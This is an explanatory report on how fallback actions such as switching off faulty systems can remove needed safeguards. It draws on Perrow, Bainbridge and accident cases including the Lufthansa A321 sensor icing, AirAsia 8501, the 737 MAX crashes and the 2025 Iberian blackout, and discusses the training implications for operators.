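# Training operators for rare cascading failures in which the standard fallback can remove safeguards

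## What are fallback actions, safeguards and cascading failures?

People who run aircraft, power stations, refineries and electricity grids decide in advance what to do when something breaks. Most of these fallback actions simplify the system by switching off or disconnecting the faulty part, stopping the process, or handing control back to a person. They usually work, but in a few emergencies the same action also removes a safeguard that somebody still needs, and a fault that was more or less under control gets worse. Training operators for these emergencies is difficult because they are rare and the harmful habit is usually one that instructors have good reason to teach.

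In an invented example, a faulty electric heater overheats in a bedroom and sets a curtain smouldering. The circuit breaker trips and cuts power to the heater, as intended. But the hallway smoke alarm is on the same circuit, and its backup battery went flat months ago, so the alarm can't wake the household.

Tripping the breaker is a *fallback action*, a prepared response that moves a system to a simpler or supposedly safer condition when something fails. Either a device, as here, or a person can take it. The action leads to a *safe state*, a condition in which designers expect the system to do no harm, such as stopped, isolated or under manual control. The smoke alarm is a *safeguard*, which is any function, barrier, margin or person that prevents a failure from causing harm or limits the harm. The breaker is also a safeguard, and so is a light sleeper in the next room. The whole sequence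 is a small *cascading failure*, a failure whose effects, or the responses to it, cause further failures.

The breaker isn't defective, and the dead circuit is safe against the danger the electrician had in mind. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that accidents can come from parts that all work but interact unsafely. An electrician could remove the problem in an afternoon by wiring the alarm separately, and where such a repair is available, it is probably better than any amount of training. Training matters for the connections that nobody has found yet, or that cost too much to remove.

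### Why rare cascades are hard to prepare for

The best-known account of such accidents is *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who turned to the subject after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow sorted technologies by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, and argued that a system with a lot of both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

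Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unplanned ways, producing sequences of events that operators cannot see or understand at the time. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists the sources of these interactions: parts that sit close together, connections that several parts share, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of the plant only indirectly. The heater's circuit is one such shared connection. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. A tightly coupled process cannot be paused, its steps have a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and there is little slack in supplies or staff.

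A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so people understand what is happening when it fails and still cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and the dean can reverse a bad decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures combine in ways that no designer planned for, and the effects spread before anyone has worked out what they are.

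This combination makes it difficult to choose a fallback. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, puts Perrow's threshold for complexity at the point where no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action. A fallback is such an action, and the operator takes it in a hurry. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow added that operators facing an event they cannot understand usually assume that it is something they do understand, and act on that. Past accidents help less than one would hope, because an operator would have to remember each warning for years, almost never use it, and recall it instantly in a crisis. Even then, the warning would help only if the operator knew which type of accident was under way.

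Perrow also saw a conflict over who should decide. Tight coupling requires immediate, centralised responses that an organisation can write down and drill, but complexity requires discretion on the spot, because only the people close to the equipment have much chance of noticing an odd interaction between small faults. He found no clear solution short of massive redesign.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties but not his pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. Engineers can also remove hazards, decouple parts and fit interlocks, which often makes the system simpler. They can limit harm without knowing every cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. This seems right, and it matters for training, because a crew can practise protecting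 a vital function without rehearsing every way they might lose it. Perrow himself accepted that safety systems, backups and good training help, but he claimed that they cannot keep up with complexity. He applied this claim narrowly. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserved the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, and attributed several of the most famous industrial disasters to avoidable management failures.

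Proponents of a rival school, High Reliability Theory, put more faith in training and in learning from experience. They cite organisations with good safety records, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. Dulac and colleagues reply that those systems owe much of their safety to loose coupling. For example, controllers keep aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. If so, we can learn rather little from their record about how far training can go in a plant where nobody has that time.

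While Perrow studied systems, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the people who operate them. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, typically including taking over in abnormal conditions. But an operator who spends years watching a process run gets no practice at running it, and skills fade with disuse, especially fine timing. She cited studies in which experienced operators brought a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. Years of monitoring may turn an expert back into a novice. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must step in.

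Operators of automated plants also know less about the current state of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from an automatic controller has to act before developing that understanding.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. Some processes do not allow this. Her example is an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised instead. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. With slower failures, operators may be able to "buy time" with heavily drilled manual responses, provided that they practise often on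 a realistic simulator and that somebody understands the possible failures well enough to be sure of covering every category. Rare cascades are a problem for that last condition, because a drilled response covers only the categories of failure that its designers thought of.

Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's experiments, so it does not measure the size of any of these effects. It has still remained relevant. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) examined case studies from three domains to identify where the ironies persist.

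### The tools of preparation

A *memory item* is an emergency step that the crew must do from memory, before anyone opens a checklist. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, quotes the American regulator's reason for having them, which is that the crew must act so quickly that looking up the step is impractical, because they might lose control of the aircraft in the meantime.

A *checklist* covers nearly everything else. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014), a NASA study, gives the regulator's definitions of "procedure" and "checklist", which people often confuse. A procedure is a set of actions or decisions that achieves a stated objective, and a checklist is a physical aid for overcoming the limits of human memory. Emergency checklists contain procedures. They may also have a condition statement just below the title, which briefly describes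 the situation so that pilots can confirm they have opened the right checklist, and "if" items that send pilots to different steps depending on what the aircraft is doing.

Operators choose an *event-based procedure* by first diagnosing which fault has occurred, and a *symptom-based procedure* by identifying which vital function is under threat, whatever the cause. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, nuclear plants used to write event-based procedures for the accidents analysed in their safety reports, mostly accidents with a single starting event. Experience at some plants then showed a need for instructions that would keep the plant safe however the trouble began. Symptom-based procedures help in rare cascades because an operator can see that cooling is falling without knowing why. But they still have to specify an action, and that action can have side effects.

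*Recognition training* is practice in identifying the type of emergency from the available cues. Bainbridge thought simple pictures of a control panel were adequate for some of this training, but only when the fault can be identified from steady readings and the operator has time to wait for them to settle. Training for faults that must be identified from how readings change requires a moving simulation. A *simulator exercise* provides this by having the crew work through an emergency on a model of the system, ranging from a crude program to a full replica of the cockpit or control room.

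Bainbridge saw limits to each of these tools. Recognition training does not teach people to handle unknown faults or to choose the corrective action. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill in the gaps, and she found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can teach general strategies by presenting events unknown to the trainee.

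### Four ways a fallback can remove a safeguard

The following categories are this report's own, meant to make cases from different industries easier to compare. A real accident may well fit more than one. Each can be illustrated with the example of the house with the heater.

1. *The switched-off part also served a needed function.* This is the breaker and the smoke alarm. The next section follows the problem into the cockpit of an Airbus A321.

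2. *The remedy for one danger uses up the margin against another.* The householder shuts the bedroom windows to starve the smouldering curtain of air. The fire slows, and the people in the room have less clean air to breathe. Every device in the house still works, but there is less time to get out.

3. *The remedy belongs to a different fault with similar symptoms.* The family have headaches and notice a stale smell. They blame the heater and cut the power. In fact the flue of the gas stove is blocked, and the power was driving the fan that cleared the fumes.

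4. *The safe state, or the people who take over, cannot carry the load.* With the alarm dead, someone offers to sit up and keep watch. Bainbridge cites research on vigilance which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Or the family plug their other heaters into the one circuit that still works, and it trips as well.

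These problems call for different preparation. An engineer can find a shared function on a wiring diagram years before a failure. With a shrinking margin, the crew needs to know how much remains and how fast it is going. An overloaded fallback may look fine until someone tests it under a realistic load, including with tired people. Better recognition directly helps only when the crew has mistaken the fault. For example, a householder who knows exactly what is wrong with the heater still loses the alarm when the breaker trips.

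Nuclear regulators already treat the emergency response as a possible source of damage. Under an IAEA safety guide, emergency procedures at sites with several reactors should account for damage that spreads from one unit to another and for damage caused by actions taken at one unit.

### What accident reports leave out

Fallbacks are still generally worth using. The textbook chapter *Complexity, Control and Sociological Models* credits backup mechanisms, safety systems and elaborate procedures with making aviation, nuclear power and medicine relatively safe from any single failure. EASA likewise expects flight deck defences to catch the vast majority of memory errors before they do harm. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that system accidents are rare and that accidents caused by the failure of a single component are vastly more frequent. When a single component fails, switching it off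 is usually sensible.

Accident reports give a different impression because they leave out cases where no accident happened. When a breaker trips and the house does not burn down, nobody writes a report. Perrow describes the same gap in industry. Investigators find conditions A and B at the site of an accident and blame them, but no one investigates the plants that had A and B and no accident. The accident may also have depended on a condition C that nobody noticed. Hindsight also affects the reports, since much of what they list as operator error did not count as error until someone understood how the accident happened.

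Suppose a fallback safely ends 999 of every 1,000 faults and makes one worse. Investigators study the one that got worse, so the fallback did harm in every case in their files. Counts of the uneventful cases are scarce. Perrow mentions a partial one, a US government tally of 17 chemical releases over 20 years that had the potential for catastrophe but lacked the other conditions for it.

An accident report can show that a fallback is able to remove a safeguard, and often how, step by step, but not how likely this is. It is also a poor reason to teach operators to hesitate. With the invented numbers, a course that prevents harm in the one bad case but makes crews slower in the other 999 could easily do more harm than good.

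## How can switching off a faulty system remove protection a flight crew still needs?

When an Airbus pilot pulls back on the sidestick, it sends an electrical signal to the flight control computers (the A320 family has seven), which move the control surfaces. This system, called fly-by-wire, lets engineers build in limits that prevent certain dangerous maneuvers even if the pilot pulls as hard as possible. But the limits depend on sensors and power supplies that can fail, and a pilot who switches off the faulty part may also switch off the limits.

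### What the computers prevent

The most important limit here is the one that guards against a stall. A wing's lift depends on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the wing. Past a certain angle, the wing stalls, meaning that the air separates from its upper surface and lift falls. The crew can recover only by reducing the angle, normally by pushing the nose down. A wing can stall at any airspeed.

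The German accident bureau, BFU (2015), explains how the computers of an A321 limit the angle of attack. With the autopilot off, the protection starts when the measured angle reaches a threshold called AlphaProt. Each stick position then corresponds to a particular angle of attack. Pulling fully back gives the highest angle allowed, AlphaMax, and if the pilot lets go, the computers move the nose until the measured angle returns to AlphaProt. With the autopilot on, the protection starts when the autopilot disconnects, at AlphaProt plus 1°.

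The AlphaProt and AlphaMax thresholds fall as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises, because the wing reaches its limit at a smaller angle of attack. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how test crews measure this limit by raising the angle until the shaking would deter a pilot from going further, then repeating the test at various Mach numbers.

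A *control law* is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In *normal law*, all the protections work. After certain failures, the computers revert to *alternate law*, which has fewer protections, or to *direct law*, which has none. The figures below come from the A320 manuals quoted in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), the Indonesian investigators' report on AirAsia flight 8501.

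| Quantity | Normal law | Alternate law |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the airframe, flaps retracted | +2.5 g to −1 g | Similar limits |
| Nose attitude | At most 30° up or 15° down | No limit |
| Bank angle | At most 67°, returning to 33° if the pilot releases the stick | No limit |
| Angle of attack | At most AlphaMax, even with the stick fully back | A gentle nose-down signal near stalling speed, and an audible stall warning |

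Alternate law is itself a fallback, and it is not dangerous when the crew expects it. According to an Airbus safety article reprinted by KNKT, conventional airliners have no more stall protection than an Airbus in direct law. Their pilots have always had to prevent stalls themselves, but an Airbus pilot has to start doing so mid-flight, usually because something else has just gone wrong.

### The A321: two frozen sensors and a good one

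On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people on board. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow. Each fed an air data reference (ADR), a unit that processes the reading for the flight control computers. The computers compared the three values and rejected any ADR that differed too much from the average. While ADRs 1 and 2 were in use, the computers based their calculations on those two and used the third only as a check.

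This arrangement works well when one sensor fails, but here two failed in the same way. About eight minutes after take-off, in outside air at −35°C, vanes 1 and 2 froze at nearly the same angle, and the computers kept using a constant value of about 4.5°. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, water had frozen under a part of the vane called the slinger. The BFU attended a later examination of the sensors and found no contamination or damage that would explain the blockage.

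Nothing happened at first, because the frozen reading of 4.5° was below AlphaProt. But the aircraft was climbing and its Mach number was rising, so AlphaProt fell towards that reading. The captain noticed that the band marking AlphaProt on the speed display was growing unusually fast. This normally means that the aircraft is getting too slow, so the co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let it accelerate. That would have been a reasonable response to a real approach to a stall, but with the vanes frozen it made matters worse, because more speed lowered AlphaProt further.

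The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot, with the AlphaProt threshold at 4.2°, 0.3° below the false reading. The protection had allowed an extra degree while the autopilot was on, so it now activated immediately and lowered the nose. The crew's first fallback, taking over by hand, had set off the descent, although the autopilot would have disconnected by itself if the threshold had fallen much further. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the disconnection, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below the top of the climb.

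Pulling back on the stick worked because AlphaMax was 5.8° when the trouble began. That was higher than the frozen reading, so a pilot who pulled far enough could still command a higher angle of attack than the computers measured. At a high enough Mach number, AlphaMax would have dropped below the reading. Full back stick would then have commanded a lower angle than the computers measured, and the nose would have kept going down. EASA was describing this worst case when it warned that backward stick might not stop the descent. A descending aircraft also tends to gain speed, which lowers the thresholds further.

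The computers had meanwhile rejected ADR 3, the only one with a working sensor, because its readings differed from those of the other two. For almost an hour the captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back to fly level. The crew searched their handbook but found no procedure that fitted. They reset the two flight augmentation computers, which control the rudder and calculate speed limits, but this did not help. Before resetting both at once, they messaged the airline's technicians to ask if they could. The technicians replied that they could, but that it would put the aircraft in alternate law.

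A maintenance message on board pointed to sensor 3, and the technicians suggested switching off ADR 3 if necessary. The crew did so, saw no change and switched it back on. They had picked the healthy unit, much as crews have sometimes shut down the healthy engine. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen, and five minutes later that switching off ADR 2 alone might be enough. Switching it off worked. With ADR 3 already rejected, the computers had only one unit left and went into alternate law, which has no AlphaProt, so the captain could let go of the stick. The crew spent the rest of the flight getting used to the changed aircraft and landed normally.

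The fallback was the right one in this case, and it removed less protection than one might think. The stall protection was working from a constant reading, so it could not have detected a real increase in the angle of attack. An accident near Perpignan in 2008 shows how dangerous that is. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered an A320's angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing, and vanes 1 and 2 later froze in the cruise. The crew then slowed the aircraft to test the stall protection, which the frozen vanes had disabled. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board.

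### What the emergency directive told crews to do

Airbus sent operators a procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. Crews were to switch off two of the three ADRs and so deliberately put the aircraft in alternate law. The American regulator, the FAA, followed with its own emergency directives. Its wording for the larger A330 and A340, which have the same systems, appears in the Federal Register (2015), with two sets of cues:

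- The aircraft is flying steadily with wings level, and the black-and-amber AlphaProt strip completely and permanently hides the amber strip that marks the lowest selectable speed.
- The aircraft is above the lowest selectable speed, but the nose keeps dropping and pulling back on the stick does not stop it. In this case the crew must act immediately.

The conditions on these cues matter because the protection sometimes activates correctly. A turn or a sharp pull really does raise the angle of attack, so the crew should judge the strip only in steady flight. Low speed can also correctly trigger the protection. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes a 2012 approach to Paris in which the crew of an Air France A321 did not notice that they were losing speed. The protection activated, and nobody was hurt. If the crew had responded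 by switching off two ADRs, they would have removed a working safeguard close to the ground.

However, the procedure is close to a symptom-based one, because crews do not have to find out which vanes have frozen. They can switch off any two ADRs, or only one more if one was already out of service before departure. The Lufthansa crew and their technicians needed most of an hour to reach a diagnosis that later crews can skip.

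The FAA also listed some of the drawbacks. The crew loses stall protection and the other limits that disappear in alternate law, and should probably expect to fly by hand without autothrust, the system that sets engine power automatically. The Lufthansa crew got their autopilot back, but BFU notes that after they had switched off one ADR, the flight augmentation computers still had two available. A crew that follows the directive keeps only one. The crew may also get false stall warnings, a risk that AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* also reports. This is probably because the remaining ADR may be connected to a frozen vane. False warnings are awkward here because the correct response to a stall warning is to lower the nose, and the crew has just stopped the aircraft from lowering its nose when it should not have. The FAA therefore told A330 and A340 crews not to increase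 speed and to consider using the flight path vector, a symbol that shows where the aircraft is actually going.

A crew needs to know which protection has gone wrong, and some published accounts would mislead them. Alpha Protection guards against a stall, and it lowers the nose because that is how an aircraft recovers from one. AIN's *Airbus AD Revisited* wrongly describes it as a guard against overspeed, but lowering the nose of an aircraft that is flying too fast would make it go faster.

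A handbook change was the quickest remedy available, and the FAA estimated that it would take one hour of work per aircraft, or $85. It was not the first attempt to fix the problem. An article reposted in Grams luftfartsblogg's *max ogsa airbus har hatt sine problemer* (2019) describes an earlier A330 incident, after which crews received emergency instructions to switch off air data units. Investigators suspected the sensors' conical mounting plates, and operators had to fit flat ones from early 2013, but the A321 incident still followed. A later FAA directive for the A320 family, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, superseded both the plate change and the emergency procedure. It addressed the fault itself by requiring operators to replace certain sensors, and to inspect others and test their heating.

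### AirAsia 8501: an improvised reset

On 28 December 2014, less than three weeks after EASA's directive, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 was cruising at 32,000 feet from Surabaya to Singapore with 162 people on board. It had a persistent minor fault in the rudder travel limiter, which restricts rudder movement at high speed to prevent structural damage. Investigators later found cracked solder in the limiter's electronics.

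The airline had recorded 23 such faults on this aircraft in a year, increasingly often, and mechanics had mostly dealt with them by resetting computers. Pilots also had an approved reset, shown on the cockpit screen. They used buttons to switch the two flight augmentation computers off and on again, one at a time. On 19 December the fault appeared 22 times during two flights, and the crew cleared it this way each time without harm, so the reset did not look dangerous.

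On 25 December the captain of the accident flight encountered the same fault on the ground and watched an engineer reset the computers differently, by pulling their circuit breakers. The captain asked if he could do this himself. The engineer said he could reset the computers whenever the instruction to do so appeared on the screen.

During the accident flight the fault came back four times in under 15 minutes. The crew used the buttons for the first three. After the fourth, the flight recorder showed that computer 1 lost electrical power, followed 17 seconds later by computer 2. The pattern matched the one recorded on 25 December. KNKT inferred from the electrical data that somebody had probably pulled the breakers, since the crew did not mention it in the published excerpts from the voice recording.

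With both computers out, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected and the aircraft went into alternate law. The power loss had also moved the rudder 2° to the left, and no computer was left to correct it. Whoever pulled the breakers also pushed them back in, which restored power but not the computers' functions. Those return only after a pilot also presses the buttons. Computer 1 regained power five seconds before computer 2 lost it, so the crew may have thought they were resetting one computer at a time with the other in service, when in fact neither was working.

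The aircraft rolled left, and neither pilot touched the stick for nine seconds, a delay consistent with experiments on startled pilots. By then the bank had reached 54°. The first officer levelled the wings too abruptly, pulled back on the stick and kept pulling. The nose rose to about 45°, whereas normal law would have stopped it at 30°. The aircraft climbed to about 38,500 feet and lost nearly all its speed. It then stalled and rolled to 104°.

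This time the stall warning was genuine, and it sounded almost continuously for more than three minutes, until the recording ended just above the sea. Nobody on board survived. The first officer had held his stick fully back for most of that time. The captain called "pull down" several times, an ambiguous order that the first officer took to mean pull, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*. The two sidesticks are not mechanically connected, and the computers add their signals together. At about 28,300 feet the wings and nose were briefly level, though the angle of attack was still 41°. The captain was pushing his stick 15° forward and the first officer was pulling his 16° back, so the two inputs almost cancelled out. The captain could have taken sole control by holding down a button on his stick, but he pressed it twice, for two seconds and for five.

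The missing protections would very probably have prevented the stall, since the angle-of-attack limit exists to contain the kind of pulling the first officer did. But losing them does not by itself cause a stall, as the Lufthansa crew had flown for nearly an hour in alternate law without trouble. They entered it deliberately, in level flight and after the technicians had told them what would change, whereas the AirAsia crew entered it by accident, with the aircraft already rolling, and probably without knowing why.

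Neither pilot had been trained on the A320 to recover from extreme attitudes, although the captain had received such training on the Boeing 737. He had also practised stall recovery in alternate law when he qualified on the A320. The airline told KNKT that neither the regulator nor the training manual required extreme-attitude training on the A320. The manual claimed that fly-by-wire protections removed the need for it on protected Airbus aircraft. This reasoning holds only while the protections are on, and crews need the training most after a fallback has removed them.

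The handbook required the crew to limit in-flight computer resets to a published list, and to "consider and fully understand the consequences" before touching any other computer. KNKT thought that a pilot could read this as permission to pull other breakers. Few pilots could have met the condition in this case. They would have had to know that restoring a computer's power would not necessarily restore its function, and that the order in which they pulled the breakers could move the rudder.

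Instead of switching off the system, the crew could have used a cockpit button to silence its repeating alert for the rest of the flight. If both computers lose the rudder-limiting function, the limit stays locked where it was, so the alert was the immediate nuisance. KNKT found in simulator sessions that the button effectively stopped the distraction, though the manual reserves it for false alerts. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) reports that the investigators asked Airbus to develop a better way for pilots to manage repeated warnings.

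### The 737 MAX: a prescribed switch that disabled the remedy

The Boeing 737 MAX had a prescribed fallback that was hard to complete. Software called MCAS could lower the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger it repeatedly. Pilots can also move the stabiliser, either with thumb switches on the control column that operate an electric motor or with a wheel beside each seat that moves it by cable. This adjustment, called *trim*, spares the pilot from constantly pushing or pulling the control column.

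Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and to move two cutout switches. This cut power to the stabiliser motor, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches that pilots used for electric trim, the quickest way to undo what MCAS had done. On the previous generation of 737, one of the cutout switches disabled only the automatic trim, but on the MAX either one disabled the pilots' electric trim as well.

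After the cutout, the pilots could move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel. The wheel gets harder to turn as airspeed rises and as the stabiliser moves further from its proper position, because the air presses harder on the tail. Pulling back on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load. Manuals for early 737s described a technique in which the pilots briefly stopped pulling, turned the wheel while the load was lower, and then pulled again. But the nose drops while they aren't pulling, and a crew close to the ground may not have enough height to do this.

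On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew used the cutout against a malfunctioning MCAS, trimmed by hand and reached Jakarta. The next day another crew, flying the same aircraft as flight 610, countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches but never used the cutout, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not trim by hand. Near the end they apparently restored electric power to the trim system, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The crash killed 157 people.

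A crew with enough presence of mind could have used the electric trim to bring the nose up before cutting its power. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing told pilots in a bulletin that they could do this but did not make it a required step, and a pilot under pressure can easily miss an optional remark.

In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumptions behind the procedure. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unintended MCAS movement and respond correctly with the column, the electric trim and then the cutout. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it, so the test pilots did not get the simultaneous stall warning and speed and altitude disagreement alerts that the real crews faced. The Board found that the crews on the accident flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight did not respond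 as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots when assessing such failures.

### Why the outcomes differed

The A321 crew gave up a safeguard that had already failed. The AirAsia crew gave up several that still worked, and the MAX crew lost a working function that they needed to undo the damage already done. Before switching something off, a crew therefore needs to know which other functions depend on it and whether they will need those functions in the next few minutes.

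Timing also mattered. The Lufthansa crew switched off ADR 2 when the aircraft was level and the captain could hold it there. In a steep descent, the same action might have been just as necessary, and the directive requires it, but the crew would have had to take over a less stable aircraft. On the MAX, the order of the steps could determine whether the last one was physically possible. Designers can specify an order in a procedure only if they have tested it with the aircraft as far out of trim as the fault can put it.

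The Airbus directive listed the drawbacks of its procedure within five weeks of the incident, which is perhaps its most useful feature for training. An instructor can use the warning about false stall alerts to have a crew experience one in the simulator. The AirAsia captain had nothing comparable for the circuit breakers. He had seen the reset on a parked aircraft, where losing both computers does not affect the flight path.

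## How can the right action for one danger cause another in power plants, refineries and grids?

The flight crews lost protection by switching something off, but operators of grids, reactors and refineries can lose it even when every device responds as commanded. A large process has to stay within several limits at once, and a correction that moves it away from one limit can push it towards another. In the four accidents below, people took some of the harmful actions and automatic equipment took the others. The distinction matters because training can only change what people do.

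| Accident | Danger seen | Response | Who or what acted | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian grid, 2025 | Power swinging between regions | Reduce exports, reconnect lines, disconnect reactors | Grid operators | Room for the voltage to rise |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Apparently too much water in the cooling circuit | Cut the flow of emergency cooling water | Reactor operators | Water covering the fuel |
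| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | A pipe break that sensors could no longer rule out | Close the condenser valves | Automatic logic, after operators had already closed one valve | Cooling that needed no pumps |
| Torrance refinery, 2015 | A vibrating machine, then escaping steam | Go to standby, then reduce the steam | Automatic controls, then supervisors | The barrier between flammable vapour and air |

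### The Iberian blackout: calming the swings raised the voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity, in some regions for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by engineers from two countries that the blackout did not affect. The panel's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

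Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*. The current in a European grid reverses direction 100 times a second, and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and transformers keep taking in energy and giving it back. This exchange does no useful work, but operators have to keep it in balance. By convention, equipment built around coils absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage, while equipment that behaves like a capacitor supplies it and raises the voltage. A long high-voltage line does both. It absorbs more than it supplies when heavily loaded and supplies more than it absorbs when lightly loaded, so a grid with lightly loaded lines tends towards high voltage. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, which are large coils unrelated to nuclear reactors.

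The danger that day first appeared as an oscillation, in which groups of generators speed up and slow down against each other, sending power back and forth between them. If the swings grow, they can disconnect regions of a grid from each other. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08, mainly affected Spain and Portugal. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the continental grid swung against each other about once every five seconds.

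The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance, reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting lines inside the country. This damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose. ENTSO-E notes that it stayed within the operating range. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors to hold the voltage up when it dipped during the oscillations. Connecting reactors helped steady the voltage until 12:32, but at that point only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and the rest could be connected only by hand, when someone decided to do it.

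Nothing looked urgent once the oscillations had died away and voltages had settled below 420 kV on the nominally 400 kV network. Then, from 12:32, the voltage began to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Under Spanish rules, these plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed proportional to their output, whatever the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, although they needed to absorb more to hold the voltage down. Rooftop solar systems were probably switching themselves off too, and neither the transmission operator nor the local network operators could see most of them.

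Three large losses followed:

- At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 MW of generation.
- At 12:33:16, plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected.
- At 12:33:17, another 928 MW began to disconnect in five provinces.

Disconnecting is itself a fallback action. A plant that trips on high voltage sensibly protects its own equipment. But it also stops absorbing reactive power, so every trip raised the voltage for the plants still connected.

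Spain's rules left a margin of either 5 kV or nothing between the highest voltage the grid was allowed to reach and the voltage at which a plant was allowed to disconnect. The 400 kV network could reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Power Magazine, Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. Some plants disconnected even earlier because their owners had set the protection below the required limits or without the time delay that would have kept them connected through a brief spike.

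The overvoltage that brought down Spain's grid was also too brief to count as a violation on the European incident scale. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's full report, reposted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

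The last line of defence was automatic load shedding. When a grid loses generation, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls, so relays disconnect pumps and groups of customers until consumption matches supply again. The scheme worked as designed in both countries, but it was designed for a shortage of generation, and the plants were disconnecting because of high voltage. Shedding load doesn't lower the voltage, and in principle should raise it, because it reduces the load on the lines and disconnects motors that absorb reactive power.

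It is less clear whether shedding did raise the voltage further that day. ENTSO-E's chain of causes includes a further loss of reactive power absorption, by load as well as generators, but ENTSO-E does not attribute this loss to shedding. The peninsula was already falling out of step with the rest of Europe when the relays acted, so shedding probably did not determine the outcome. Disconnecting a district also disconnects its rooftop solar, and the panel wants future schemes to take this into account.

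ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, not to the damping measures or any other single cause. These factors included the oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in voltage rules and the rapid disconnection of generators. Several large conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the company that runs the Spanish transmission grid, emphasised this last point, arguing that its reactors had worked correctly and that such devices cannot replace the continuous control that certain power plants were obliged to provide. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the technical claim is reasonable, because an operator switching these coils by hand cannot keep up with a voltage that climbs within seconds. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, regarded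 Spain's frequent overvoltage disconnections in ordinary operation as symptoms of a longer-standing, systemic weakness, and noted how heavily the grid relied on reactors. Still, connecting the missing reactors in advance would have added margin, and the panel's simulations indicate that more margin could have prevented the cascade.

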